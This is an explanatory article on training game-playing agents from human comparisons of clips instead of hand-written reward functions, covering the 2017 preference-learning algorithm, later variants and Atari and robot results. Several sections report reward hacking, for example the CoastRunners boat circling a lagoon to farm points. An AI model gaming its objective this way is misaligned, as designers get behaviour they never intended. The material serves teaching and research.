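# Training Game-Playing Agents by Comparing Clips of Play, and How This Differs from Writing a Reward Function

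## Why would a game designer judge clips instead of writing a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Games suit this method because they run fast, can be restarted at any time and usually keep score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes several games, from Go to StarCraft II, in which such agents have challenged or beaten top human players.

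Someone has to decide what earns the agent a reward. A programmer can write a rule for it, or a person can watch pairs of short clips of the agent's play and pick the better clip from each pair. In the second case, another program works out a reward from those choices. The two methods require different skills and fail in different ways.

### The parts of the method, in one boat race

CoastRunners is a computer game in which the player steers a motorboat around a course. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on the screen, and responds with an action, such as steering left. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one complete run of play.

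After each action comes a reward, *r*. The agent does not try to make any single reward large; it tries to make the total large. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the standard definition: the best policy is the one with the highest expected cumulative reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a future reward counts beside an immediate one. For a single run the quantity is

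*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

The agent will give up points now for more points later if γ is close to 1, but favors immediate points if γ is close to 0. The word "expected" is needed because most games and many policies involve chance, so the same policy produces different runs and is judged by their average.

This sum accounts for racing, winning or looking good on screen only if the individual rewards do. The designer, the person whose intention the agent is supposed to meet, therefore has to express everything they care about through those rewards. Reward specification is writing by hand the function that produces them.

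### What happened in the lagoon

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, and get none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game to test its learning algorithms, and its researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

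An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and the whole route has 40 targets, so a perfect race earns 400. A loop through the three lagoon targets earns 30, so fourteen loops earn 420. If the run lasts long enough for fourteen loops, circling earns more than a perfect race, and a learning algorithm that produces this behaviour is working correctly. This outcome, in which an agent earns high reward from behaviour the designer did not want, is usually called reward hacking.

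Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the case as one of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra reward for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping makes some goals easier to learn, since an agent that steers at random may never reach the finish line, but it can also change which policy is best. According to OpenAI, though, the targets were already part of the game and were not added to help the agent learn. The score had worked well enough for human players because they already knew the purpose of a race. The researchers knew it too, and took it so much for granted that they did not notice it was missing from the reward.

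The obvious repairs are a bonus for finishing, a penalty for going backwards, and perhaps a limit on how often one target can give a reward. Each may help, but each requires the designer to guess what the agent will find next before seeing the behaviour. OpenAI concluded that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what people want, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure, and that this often works well. Ten years of progress have not removed the problem. Many of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected describe a capable agent that satisfied its objective as written but did not do what was intended.

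### Behaviour that people recognise but cannot write down

Game studios often care about how an agent carries out its task, known as its style, as much as about whether it succeeds. Style is harder to state than a goal such as winning a boat race. *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a 2021 Microsoft Research article, contrasts a stealth game, whose characters should creep along the edges of buildings, with a game about cyborg warriors, who should charge straight through. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for "stealthy" or "boisterous".

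A designer can tell from two seconds of play that an agent isn't being stealthy, but it is hard to write a reward function for stealth. A first attempt might reward the agent for staying close to walls. The agent can then collect the full reward by pressing itself against a wall under a street lamp, in full view of a guard. To fix this, the programmer adds terms for darkness, the guards' lines of sight and speed, and must then weigh all the terms against each other and against reaching the destination.

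Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) point out in *Acting with Style* that the people who decide how a game should look and feel are often not the engineers who implement its characters, and they consider it unrealistic to ask designers to learn enough reinforcement learning to adjust the code themselves. The designer therefore has to explain the intended behavior to an engineer, who turns it into a formula, and has to go through the engineer again for every correction. Aytemiz and colleagues had built a clip-judging prototype for designers, so they had a reason to favor this view, but people in the industry had said much the same a year earlier.

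For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann of Microsoft Research interviewed seventeen professionals who create game agents: seven from large-budget ("AAA") studios, four from independent studios and six from industrial research laboratories. A central difficulty in their daily work was control, because designers want a say in what a character does and a learning agent gives them little. Interviewees also said that evaluating an agent is subjective and that they had encountered reward hacking. The complaint in the title fits the cycle of changing a reward slightly and training again, which can take weeks of computation across many machines, according to Aytemiz and colleagues.

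Seventeen interviews, more than a third of them with people in research laboratories, can show which problems people run into but not how common those problems are across the industry. The remark about subjectivity matters most for the choice between formulas and clips. If the final test of a character is whether it looks right to someone, a person has to look at it at some stage. The open question is whether their judgment can do more than approve or reject a finished agent.

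*Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*, a 2022 position paper by Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, makes a similar complaint based on experiments at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA). It says reinforcement learning offers little controllability because agents exploit the environment "regardless of the intentions of the designer". The researchers wanted agents to test new game levels. In one task, the agent had to follow a designer's intended route to a destination by riding an elevator, pressing a button to create a bridge and shooting down a wall. An agent with a simple reward for getting closer to the destination never succeeded, even after 18 hours of training. An agent with a carefully tuned reward, which included sub-goals along the way, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts after about 13 and a half hours, but Sestini and colleagues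 doubt that a designer could produce such a reward. They also report that reinforcement learning found a different way to the destination, which would help with discovering exploits but not with checking the intended route.

EA, however, used imitation rather than clips. The designer plays with a controller, and the agent copies what the designer does. In the same task, this reached 90 percent success in under four minutes of training. A demonstration may therefore be the quickest way to instruct an agent when the designer can perform the behaviour. It is less useful for a monster with eight legs, or for a manoeuvre that no one in the studio has the reflexes to perform.

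Writing a reward function is not always beyond people who cannot program. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from EA, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) used a hand-written reward to train the goalkeeper's positioning in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. They argue that experts such as professional goalkeepers could define a reward of this kind, since it describes behaviour at a higher level than code does. Playtesters found the new goalkeeper more believable than the hand-coded one, and it saved 10 percent more shots. Goalkeeping probably suits this approach because a coach can name what matters, such as the angle to the striker and the distance from the line, and a game engine can measure it. Even so, the researchers list qualitative control by designers among the requirements for wider use, and they judge that current research does not fully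 meet them.

A designer can also have a language model write the reward function. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of turning a wanted behaviour into a reward function for a racing game by having a language model propose reward functions from a description in plain words.

### Two clips and a question

Learning from comparisons needs no hand-written reward formula. A program takes two short clips from the agent's recent play and shows them to a human annotator, who may or may not be the designer. The annotator says which clip is better or that they are equal. A neural network learns to give rewards that agree with these answers, and the agent trains on those rewards just as it would on a score. As the agent changes, the annotator compares new clips from its play.

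In CoastRunners, an annotator who saw one boat circling in a lagoon and another heading down the course would presumably choose the second, even if nobody had foreseen the circling. Apart from avoiding code, the method's main attraction for a designer is being able to judge what an agent has just done instead of predicting what it might do, as writing a reward function requires. The CoastRunners article suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but does not report an attempt.

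The idea came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had in mind swarms of small robots, where an expert can tell whether the swarm is doing well but can hardly demonstrate what one robot should do. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program estimates from the rankings how good any policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to find a new policy to demonstrate. The expert only needs to know which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the exit after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings without learning an estimate from them.

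In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) then looked for a way to ask the expert fewer questions. Their program chooses the next demonstration by how useful the expert's verdict is likely to be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small problems, driving a car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. No human expert took part in these experiments; a program supplied the rankings by a fixed rule, such as preferring whichever car reached the top sooner. Researchers call such answers synthetic labels. Both papers used judgements of whole trajectories, and both end by noting a weakness of this approach, which is that the expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it.

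In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an expert directly compare "trajectory snippets not whole solutions", because they reasoned that a short pair is easier to judge. Most snippets lasted ten simulation steps, but those in a bicycle-riding task lasted 300, or a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair had to start from the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could be set to any state. Here too, a program acted as the expert.

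Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined these approaches at OpenAI and DeepMind. They kept the basic loop of Akrour and colleagues and the short extracts of Wilson and colleagues, which they called segments and showed as clips of one to two seconds. The two clips in a pair no longer had to start from the same situation, and generally didn't. Deep neural networks replaced the hand-coded features of the earlier work, and paid contractors compared the clips. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time. The human time for Akrour and colleagues' 2012 experiments must be hypothetical, because a program did the ranking.

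Christiano and colleagues set themselves four aims. They wanted a method for problems without a well-specified reward function that

1. works for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it;
2. allows people who are not experts to teach the agent;
3. scales to large problems;
4. is economical with the teacher's feedback.

The first aim covers the eight-legged monster, and the second covers the designer who does not program. The other two conflict, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of play to learn a large game, far more than anyone could watch and mark. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward had to supply the feedback for the rest.

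## How do choices between clips become a reward the agent can maximise?

The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 trains the policy and a reward network at the same time. The reward network takes the agent's observation and action at one step and outputs a single number, but the annotator chooses between whole clips. The algorithm therefore needs a rule that relates each choice to the numbers for the steps in those clips.

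### Three processes that run at the same time

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on rewards from the current reward network.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to an annotator, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Training adjusts the reward network so that its rewards agree better with the answers collected so far.

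The agent's play, the annotator's comparisons and the training of the reward network run asynchronously as three processes. Recorded play goes from the first to the second, answers go from the second to the third, and the updated reward network goes back to the first. In the Atari experiments, each clip covered 25 steps of play, or about 1.7 seconds. The program stores both clips with a pair of weights (μ₁, μ₂) for the answer: (1, 0) if clip 1 is better, (0, 1) if clip 2 is better and (½, ½) for a tie. It discards pairs the annotator could not compare. For the Atari games, it also kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not heavily outnumber those about the agent's new behaviour.

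Under this arrangement, the same action can earn a different reward an hour later. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose learning algorithms that use fresh play and cope well with a changing reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same two laboratories, used deep Q-learning, which stores old play and learns from it repeatedly. Stored rewards would go out of date, so the program computed rewards from the current reward network each time instead of storing them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly relabels all the stored play after every update of the reward.

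Ibarz and colleagues also alternated between training the agent and training the reward network. The reward network stayed fixed while the agent took 100,000 steps, then trained on the enlarged set of answers. Human annotators answered in batches about every six hours, or roughly once every twelve cycles.

### From a choice to a number

The method assumes that a person tends to prefer the clip with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within the clip. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the sums that the reward network currently predicts for the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, turns them into a probability that the annotator will choose clip 1:

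*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(*R*₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other. The sum has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the annotator does not care when something happens within the clip. Whether people judge clips by partial return is disputed, and some of the methods described below start from a different assumption.

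Suppose the network predicts sums of 2 and 1. The probability that the annotator chooses clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. When the answer arrives, the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fitted it:

loss = −μ₁ log *P* − μ₂ log(1 − *P*)

Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total of this loss over the stored comparisons. Before computing the loss, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the prediction by assuming a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of those random answers would favour clip 1, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05, or 0.708.

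| Answer | Loss at 0.731 | Loss at 0.708 | Clip 1's reward | Clip 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.313 | 0.345 | rises | falls |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.313 | 1.231 | falls | rises |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 | falls | rises |

A surprising answer produces a larger loss and changes the rewards more. Without the allowance for random answers, the gradient on each clip's summed reward is equal in size to the gap between the answer and the predicted probability. If the annotator chooses clip 1, which the network gave a probability of 0.731, the gap is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and training moves the sums further apart. If the annotator chooses clip 2, the gap is 0.731, and training moves the sums closer together. A tie also moves them closer, because the network had predicted a difference that the annotator did not see.

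Suppose annotators see many pairs like this one and choose clip 1 in 73.1 percent of them. Each choice of clip 1 raises the difference between the sums a little, and each less frequent choice of clip 2 lowers it by more. These changes cancel, so the difference stays at 1. The size of a reward difference therefore reflects how reliably people prefer one clip to the other.

The allowance for random answers matters most when the network predicts a strong preference. Suppose the two sums differ by 10 and the annotator hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10 and training pushes the sums together at almost full strength. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and the push nearly vanishes, because the formula already assumes that some answers are random. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5 and 10 percent in their human-annotated experiments.

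### How a verdict on a clip reaches a single step

The agent needs a reward at every step, but each answer covers 25 steps. Because *R*₁ is a plain sum, the answer shifts the reward for each of the 25 steps equally. Identifying the step that made the clip better therefore takes many comparisons together.

In Pong, most clips show the ball crossing the screen, and some also show it passing the opponent's paddle. Pictures of the ball in mid-screen appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases in their reward largely cancel. Pictures of the ball passing the opponent appear mostly in preferred clips, so their reward rises. The network also gives similar rewards to similar pictures, so a few thousand choices can be enough to assign rewards to millions of steps that no annotator has seen.

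A network trained on whole clips may not estimate the reward for each step well. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch between training on clips and relying on estimates for single steps severely harms the agent's ability to work out which actions mattered. Their method instead updates the policy from estimates for whole segments, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated robot tasks.

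### Fixing the scale and averaging several networks

Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both clips' sums by 125, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every prediction. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the predicted probabilities, but not the ranking of the clips or which policy is best. It can still ruin training, because a learning algorithm tuned for small rewards will change the policy drastically when the rewards are large.

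Before the agent received the rewards, Christiano and colleagues shifted them to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari games and 1 for simulated robots. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05 and repeated the adjustment every 100,000 steps. They describe the adjustment as important for stable training.

A network with many adjustable weights can also memorise a few thousand answers without learning anything that holds for new clips. To check for this, the 2017 algorithm holds back about 37 percent of the answers from training. If the network predicts the training answers much better than the held-back ones, the algorithm strengthens a penalty on large weights.

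The program also trains three reward networks instead of one. Each learns from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalises each network's rewards separately, so that a network with unusually large numbers doesn't dominate, and gives the agent the average. The networks' rewards should be similar in situations that many comparisons cover and differ more where few do, so averaging reduces the effect of a poor estimate from any one network.

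### Which pairs to show

The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show the annotator. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the annotator's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks give clip 1 a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being chosen, the annotator's choice will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. The choice will probably do little to improve the networks when they already agree, as with 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74.

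Choosing pairs by uncertainty has had mixed results from the start, although the reasoning behind it is attractive. Christiano and colleagues called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation and found that in some tasks using it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than random choice in their experiments and slowed the updates of the reward. They went back to a single network and random pairs.

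Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got a better result in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks with simulated annotators. Selecting uncertain pairs worked better than selecting pairs at random for teaching a four-legged robot to walk, whether they measured uncertainty by disagreement between networks or by how close a single network's prediction came to even odds. The robot learned more from the uncertain pairs even though the simulated annotator called more of them ties.

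One explanation for the failures is that the networks disagree most about situations the agent no longer gets into. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the selected clips often showed behaviour outside what the current policy visits. Answers about these clips may make the reward more accurate overall but do little for the agent's next improvement. The paper proposes asking about behaviour the current policy produces.

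Later work has not shown that selecting which pairs to compare is essential. Adikari and colleagues sample pairs at random and report only a modest gain from choosing uncertain ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared selected with random questions for several ways of estimating uncertainty. Selection clearly helped with ensembles of networks but not with dropout, a technique that needs less computation and switches off random parts of one network. However, the comparison measured how quickly the model learned to predict preferences, and the misalignment result gives reason to distinguish this from how well an agent plays. In preference data for language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that several established selection methods did worse than random choice. Random pairs are a sensible default, and selection is worth testing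 against them on the game in question.

### When to ask

An untrained reward network outputs noise, and an agent that learns from it may develop habits that are hard to undo. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained Atari agent and trained the reward network on them before the agent started to learn. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy.

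After that, the rate of questions fell. On Atari it was roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000), where *T* is the number of frames played so far, so it halves after 5 million frames and is down to a tenth after 45 million. It never reaches zero, because a better agent reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, and a reward fitted only to early answers can train it to behave very badly.

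The exact schedule may not matter much. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of questions fixed and either doubled or halved the number asked in the first round. Neither change made much difference in most of their environments.

Early questions are also less useful because two clips of an untrained agent moving at random give an annotator little to choose between. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that Lee and colleagues tested, first rewards the agent only for reaching unfamiliar situations, and annotators start comparing clips once the agent's behaviour is varied. Adikari and colleagues begin the same way.

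### Hiding the score and the ends of games

An experiment on learning from clips proves little if the agent can learn the goal another way. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a network could learn to read it. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven of their games. They also hid the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game.

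If a game ends when the agent dies, the agent can learn to seek or avoid death even if no annotator has ever shown a preference about survival. When the learned reward is slightly positive at most steps, dying loses the agent all the reward it would have earned later, so it learns to stay alive. When the reward is slightly negative, it learns to die quickly. Comparisons can't determine which of these happens, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

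Christiano and colleagues closed this leak by no longer telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. The game still restarted, but to the agent it was one continuous run. The simulated robots had a similar problem because their runs normally stopped when they fell over, so the researchers replaced the stop with a penalty. The agent then had to learn from the comparisons that dying or falling was bad. The researchers accordingly told human annotators on Atari to treat any clip in which the agent dies as definitely bad. When a program supplied synthetic labels from the game score, it subtracted a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong.

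Hiding the ends of games from the agent makes the experiment cleaner and the task harder. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues, who also hid the ends of games, found that their agent never learned to surface. The penalty for losing a game was small, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies, which more than made up for the penalty. A studio that wants a working character, and doesn't need to prove that clips alone can teach it, could let the agent see when games end.

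### Learning the policy without a reward network

The 2017 design needs reinforcement learning because a reward describes only the present step, so the agent has to learn by playing which moves lead to more reward later. If the annotator's choices already took the future into account, a program could infer the right actions directly from those choices.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that rests on that possibility. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less short of the best available. This account of human judgement comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The method replaces the reward with the advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*), which is how much the expected total reward changes if the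 agent takes action *a* in situation *s* instead of following the best policy. Adding up the advantages in a clip gives its regret with the sign reversed, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to those sums as it did to sums of reward.

The next step removes the advantage as well. In a common variant of reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and a number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy π then chooses each action with a probability that depends directly on its advantage:

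π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*A*(*s*, *a*) / α), and therefore *A*(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*)

Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage in the preference formula with α times the logarithm of the policy's probability for that action. The policy is then the only unknown, and training adjusts it to fit the annotator's choices using the same cross-entropy loss as before.

This example leaves out discounting and sets α to 1. Each clip has two actions. The current policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in clip 1, and 0.3 and 0.2 to those in clip 2. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.20 and 0.06, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers clip 1 is 0.20 / 0.26, or 0.77. If the annotator prefers clip 1, training makes its actions more likely and those in clip 2 less likely. Added constants are no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all the actions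 in a situation must add up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best policy if people judge by regret, with some noise, and comparisons are unlimited. With limited comparisons, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. The researchers countered this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) sets out a related version that measures each action's probability against its probability under a reference policy.

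Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, it beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks if the policy received measurements of the scene, and did about as well as a method with a learned reward if the policy received camera images. It had 2.1 million adjustable weights and took 10.2 hours to train, while the learned-reward method had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

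A program produced the labels in these tests, judging clips by regret as the method assumes. Results with 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset were mixed. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the method scored 109 and the better of two rival methods scored 89. On one set for a walking robot, it scored 48 and the rivals scored 72 and 77. Because they had so few human comparisons, the researchers first trained a separate model to predict which of two clips people would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This extra step removed some of the method's simplicity, which was its main attraction.

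Another way to avoid a reward network is to learn how the game world behaves before collecting any comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) first uses unlabelled recordings to train a model that predicts which situations tend to follow from which actions, along with a policy that can pursue many different goals. Each goal corresponds to a list of numbers, and the method uses the comparisons to find the list that best fits people's choices. On a four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10 percent, though the labels were again synthetic. With human labels on three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets, the method came first on two, one of them by a very small margin, and second on the other. The method is not entirely free of a reward model, because its derivation assumes a reward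 that is a weighted sum of the features learned beforehand. The comparisons therefore still determine a reward, but one with far fewer numbers to fit than a full network.

### SP3O

Contrastive preference learning works from a fixed set of recordings. SP3O, which Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, published in August 2026, lets the agent keep playing and receiving new judgements, still without a reward network. Each round begins with the current policy playing several runs, from which the program draws pairs of clips. Several evaluators judge each pair, and the program runs the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If a share *p* of them prefer clip 1, the estimated difference in value is

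*D* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A share of 0.731 gives a difference of 1, which reverses the calculation in the earlier example. If 37 of 50 evaluators choose clip 1, the estimated difference is 1.05.

The program then changes the policy directly. If *D* is positive, it makes the actions in clip 1 more likely, and a larger *D* makes the change stronger. It reuses every pair with the clips swapped and the sign of *D* reversed, which makes the actions in clip 2 less likely. Because the clips came from a slightly older policy, the loss multiplies *D* by the ratio of new to old probability for each action. The loss also ignores any further benefit from moving a ratio beyond a set limit, which was 20 percent above or below 1 in the robot tests, so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy drastically.

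Assmus and colleagues assume that an evaluator adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how well the same agent would do from its last moment onwards. This asks less of people than regret does, since they need no idea of the best possible play. It also leads to a trade-off in the length of clips. Suppose evaluators can watch *N* steps in each round, in clips of *L* steps. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

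(1 / (1 − γ)) √(*L* log(2/δ) / *N*) + γ^(*L* − 1) ν

where ν is the largest mistake people make in estimating the future. Short clips make the last term large, because the verdict then rests mostly on guesswork about what comes next. Long clips make the square-root term large, because the same viewing time covers fewer of them. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best length did grow as the viewing budget grew, as the formula predicts.

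The main tests compared SP3O with three methods that also have no reward network but compare whole runs. They used three simulated robots, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged runner and a swimmer, and repeated each setting 100 times. Evaluators saw the same number of steps for every method that trained on a shared set of runs. As runs grew longer, SP3O's performance held steady or improved, while at least one other method got worse on every robot. For the longest runs, SP3O did best on each robot with at least one of the three clip lengths tried, but that length was not fixed in advance. A further test trained a language model to write less toxic text, using sentences instead of clips. SP3O clearly beat one of the two methods it was compared with and performed about as well as the other, and its lead grew when the model wrote longer passages.

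The evaluators were all simulated. In the robot tests, a program computed the probability of each preference from the true reward and used it to draw 50 answers per pair. For runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, the viewing budget comes to 900 pairs a round, so 100 rounds would take about 4.5 million answers. The 2017 experiments on Atari used 5,500 human answers per game. Assmus and colleagues also did not compare their method with one that uses a reward network, so their results cannot show that leaving the network out improves the agent.

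Training without a reward network requires more answers when the agent keeps playing, because each new batch of play needs new judgements. Assmus and colleagues therefore recommend this approach where feedback is easy to obtain, for example from a written rule or another AI system. They also suggest training a model to predict people's preferences, but note that this could bring back the problems of a reward model.

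## How well do agents play when clips replace the score?

Atari games and simulated robots are convenient for testing this method because they come with a score. Researchers can hide the score from an agent, train it on comparisons alone, and then use the score to measure how well it plays. Both founding experiments, in 2017 and 2018, did this.

### Seven games and eight robot tasks

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents in three ways. Some learned from human contractors' comparisons of clips, some from synthetic labels that always favoured the clip with the higher score, and some from the score itself through ordinary reinforcement learning. The third group received a reward at every step, so the researchers hoped the other two would come close to its performance but did not expect them to beat it.

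Before judging an Atari game, the contractors played it for five minutes and read a line or two about good and bad play. In Space Invaders, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. They took three to five seconds to judge an average pair of clips, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The eight robot tasks included balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged "hopper" or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 comparisons, agents came close to those trained on the real reward in all eight, although their training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task. The exception was the ant, which learned better from people, apparently because they had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

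With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A reward network tends to give some reward to whatever usually comes just before a success, so the agent gets reward earlier, much as it does with reward shaping.

The Atari games were harder. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels played as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, they eventually came close but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved but never caught up. The Space Invaders agent often passed the first level, and the Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

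The contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. But in Q*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human comparisons never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score, because contractors favoured any progress towards passing another car. However, the score-trained agent was a weak baseline, because its learning algorithm, A3C, had trouble discovering by trial and error how to pass cars. An older algorithm, DQN, did about as well when trained on the score as the contractors' agent.

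Each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three runs for Atari and five for the robots. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so the small gaps between human and synthetic labels are not very informative, though the broad pattern across fifteen tasks is better supported.

### Backflips and driving level with traffic

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which no score existed. In one, the hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. In another, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also made in under an hour.

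The third behaviour, driving level with other cars in Enduro, took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to learn. The game rewards passing cars, but the instructions for judging clips were to favour play that avoided both passing and being passed, and to accept an empty stretch of road. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each run, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers used the same settings as in the scored experiments, so the new behaviour came from the different choices between clips.

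In the 2017 work, the experiments without a score come closest to a designer's situation, but they also have the least measurement. The researchers could only show videos and describe what the agents did. They also made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly which behaviour they wanted and how the algorithm would use their answers.

### When no clip is worth choosing

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. They used six from the earlier experiment and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because their rewards are very hard for agents to discover unaided. Training lasted 50 million steps and used up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. Agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

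An annotator can only choose among behaviours that the agent already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to reach the first key. An agent pressing buttons at random dies long before that, so in almost every pair, neither clip shows anything useful. A program that compares the clips by score labels them a tie because both earn zero points, and the agent can't learn from a tie which behaviour is better.

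Suppose one in 100,000 clips from an untrained agent shows it reaching the key. A full set of 6,800 comparisons contains 13,600 clips, so the annotator has only about a 13 percent chance of ever seeing this. If the annotator does see it, the reward network gets one useful answer among thousands of ties. An agent trained on the score also struggles to find the key, but it receives the reward every time it gets there, whether or not the program picks that moment for a clip.

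Preferring clips in which the explorer heads the right way may not help the agent learn. Ibarz and colleagues found that when human annotators favoured agents that seemed to be exploring in particular directions, the resulting rewards trapped the agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

They had more success with demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine runs of each game, or about 20 minutes of play for Montezuma's Revenge and 12 for Private Eye at the 15 steps per second that the researchers assume. The agent first learned to imitate the tester and then produced the first clips for comparison, so some of them showed competent play. It then trained on the learned reward while continuing to practise the tester's moves.

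In some runs, the program also used the demonstrations to make extra labels. It paired each of the agent's 1,000 clips from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the tester's demonstrations and recorded the tester's clip as better. This produced 1,000 more labels without further human work.

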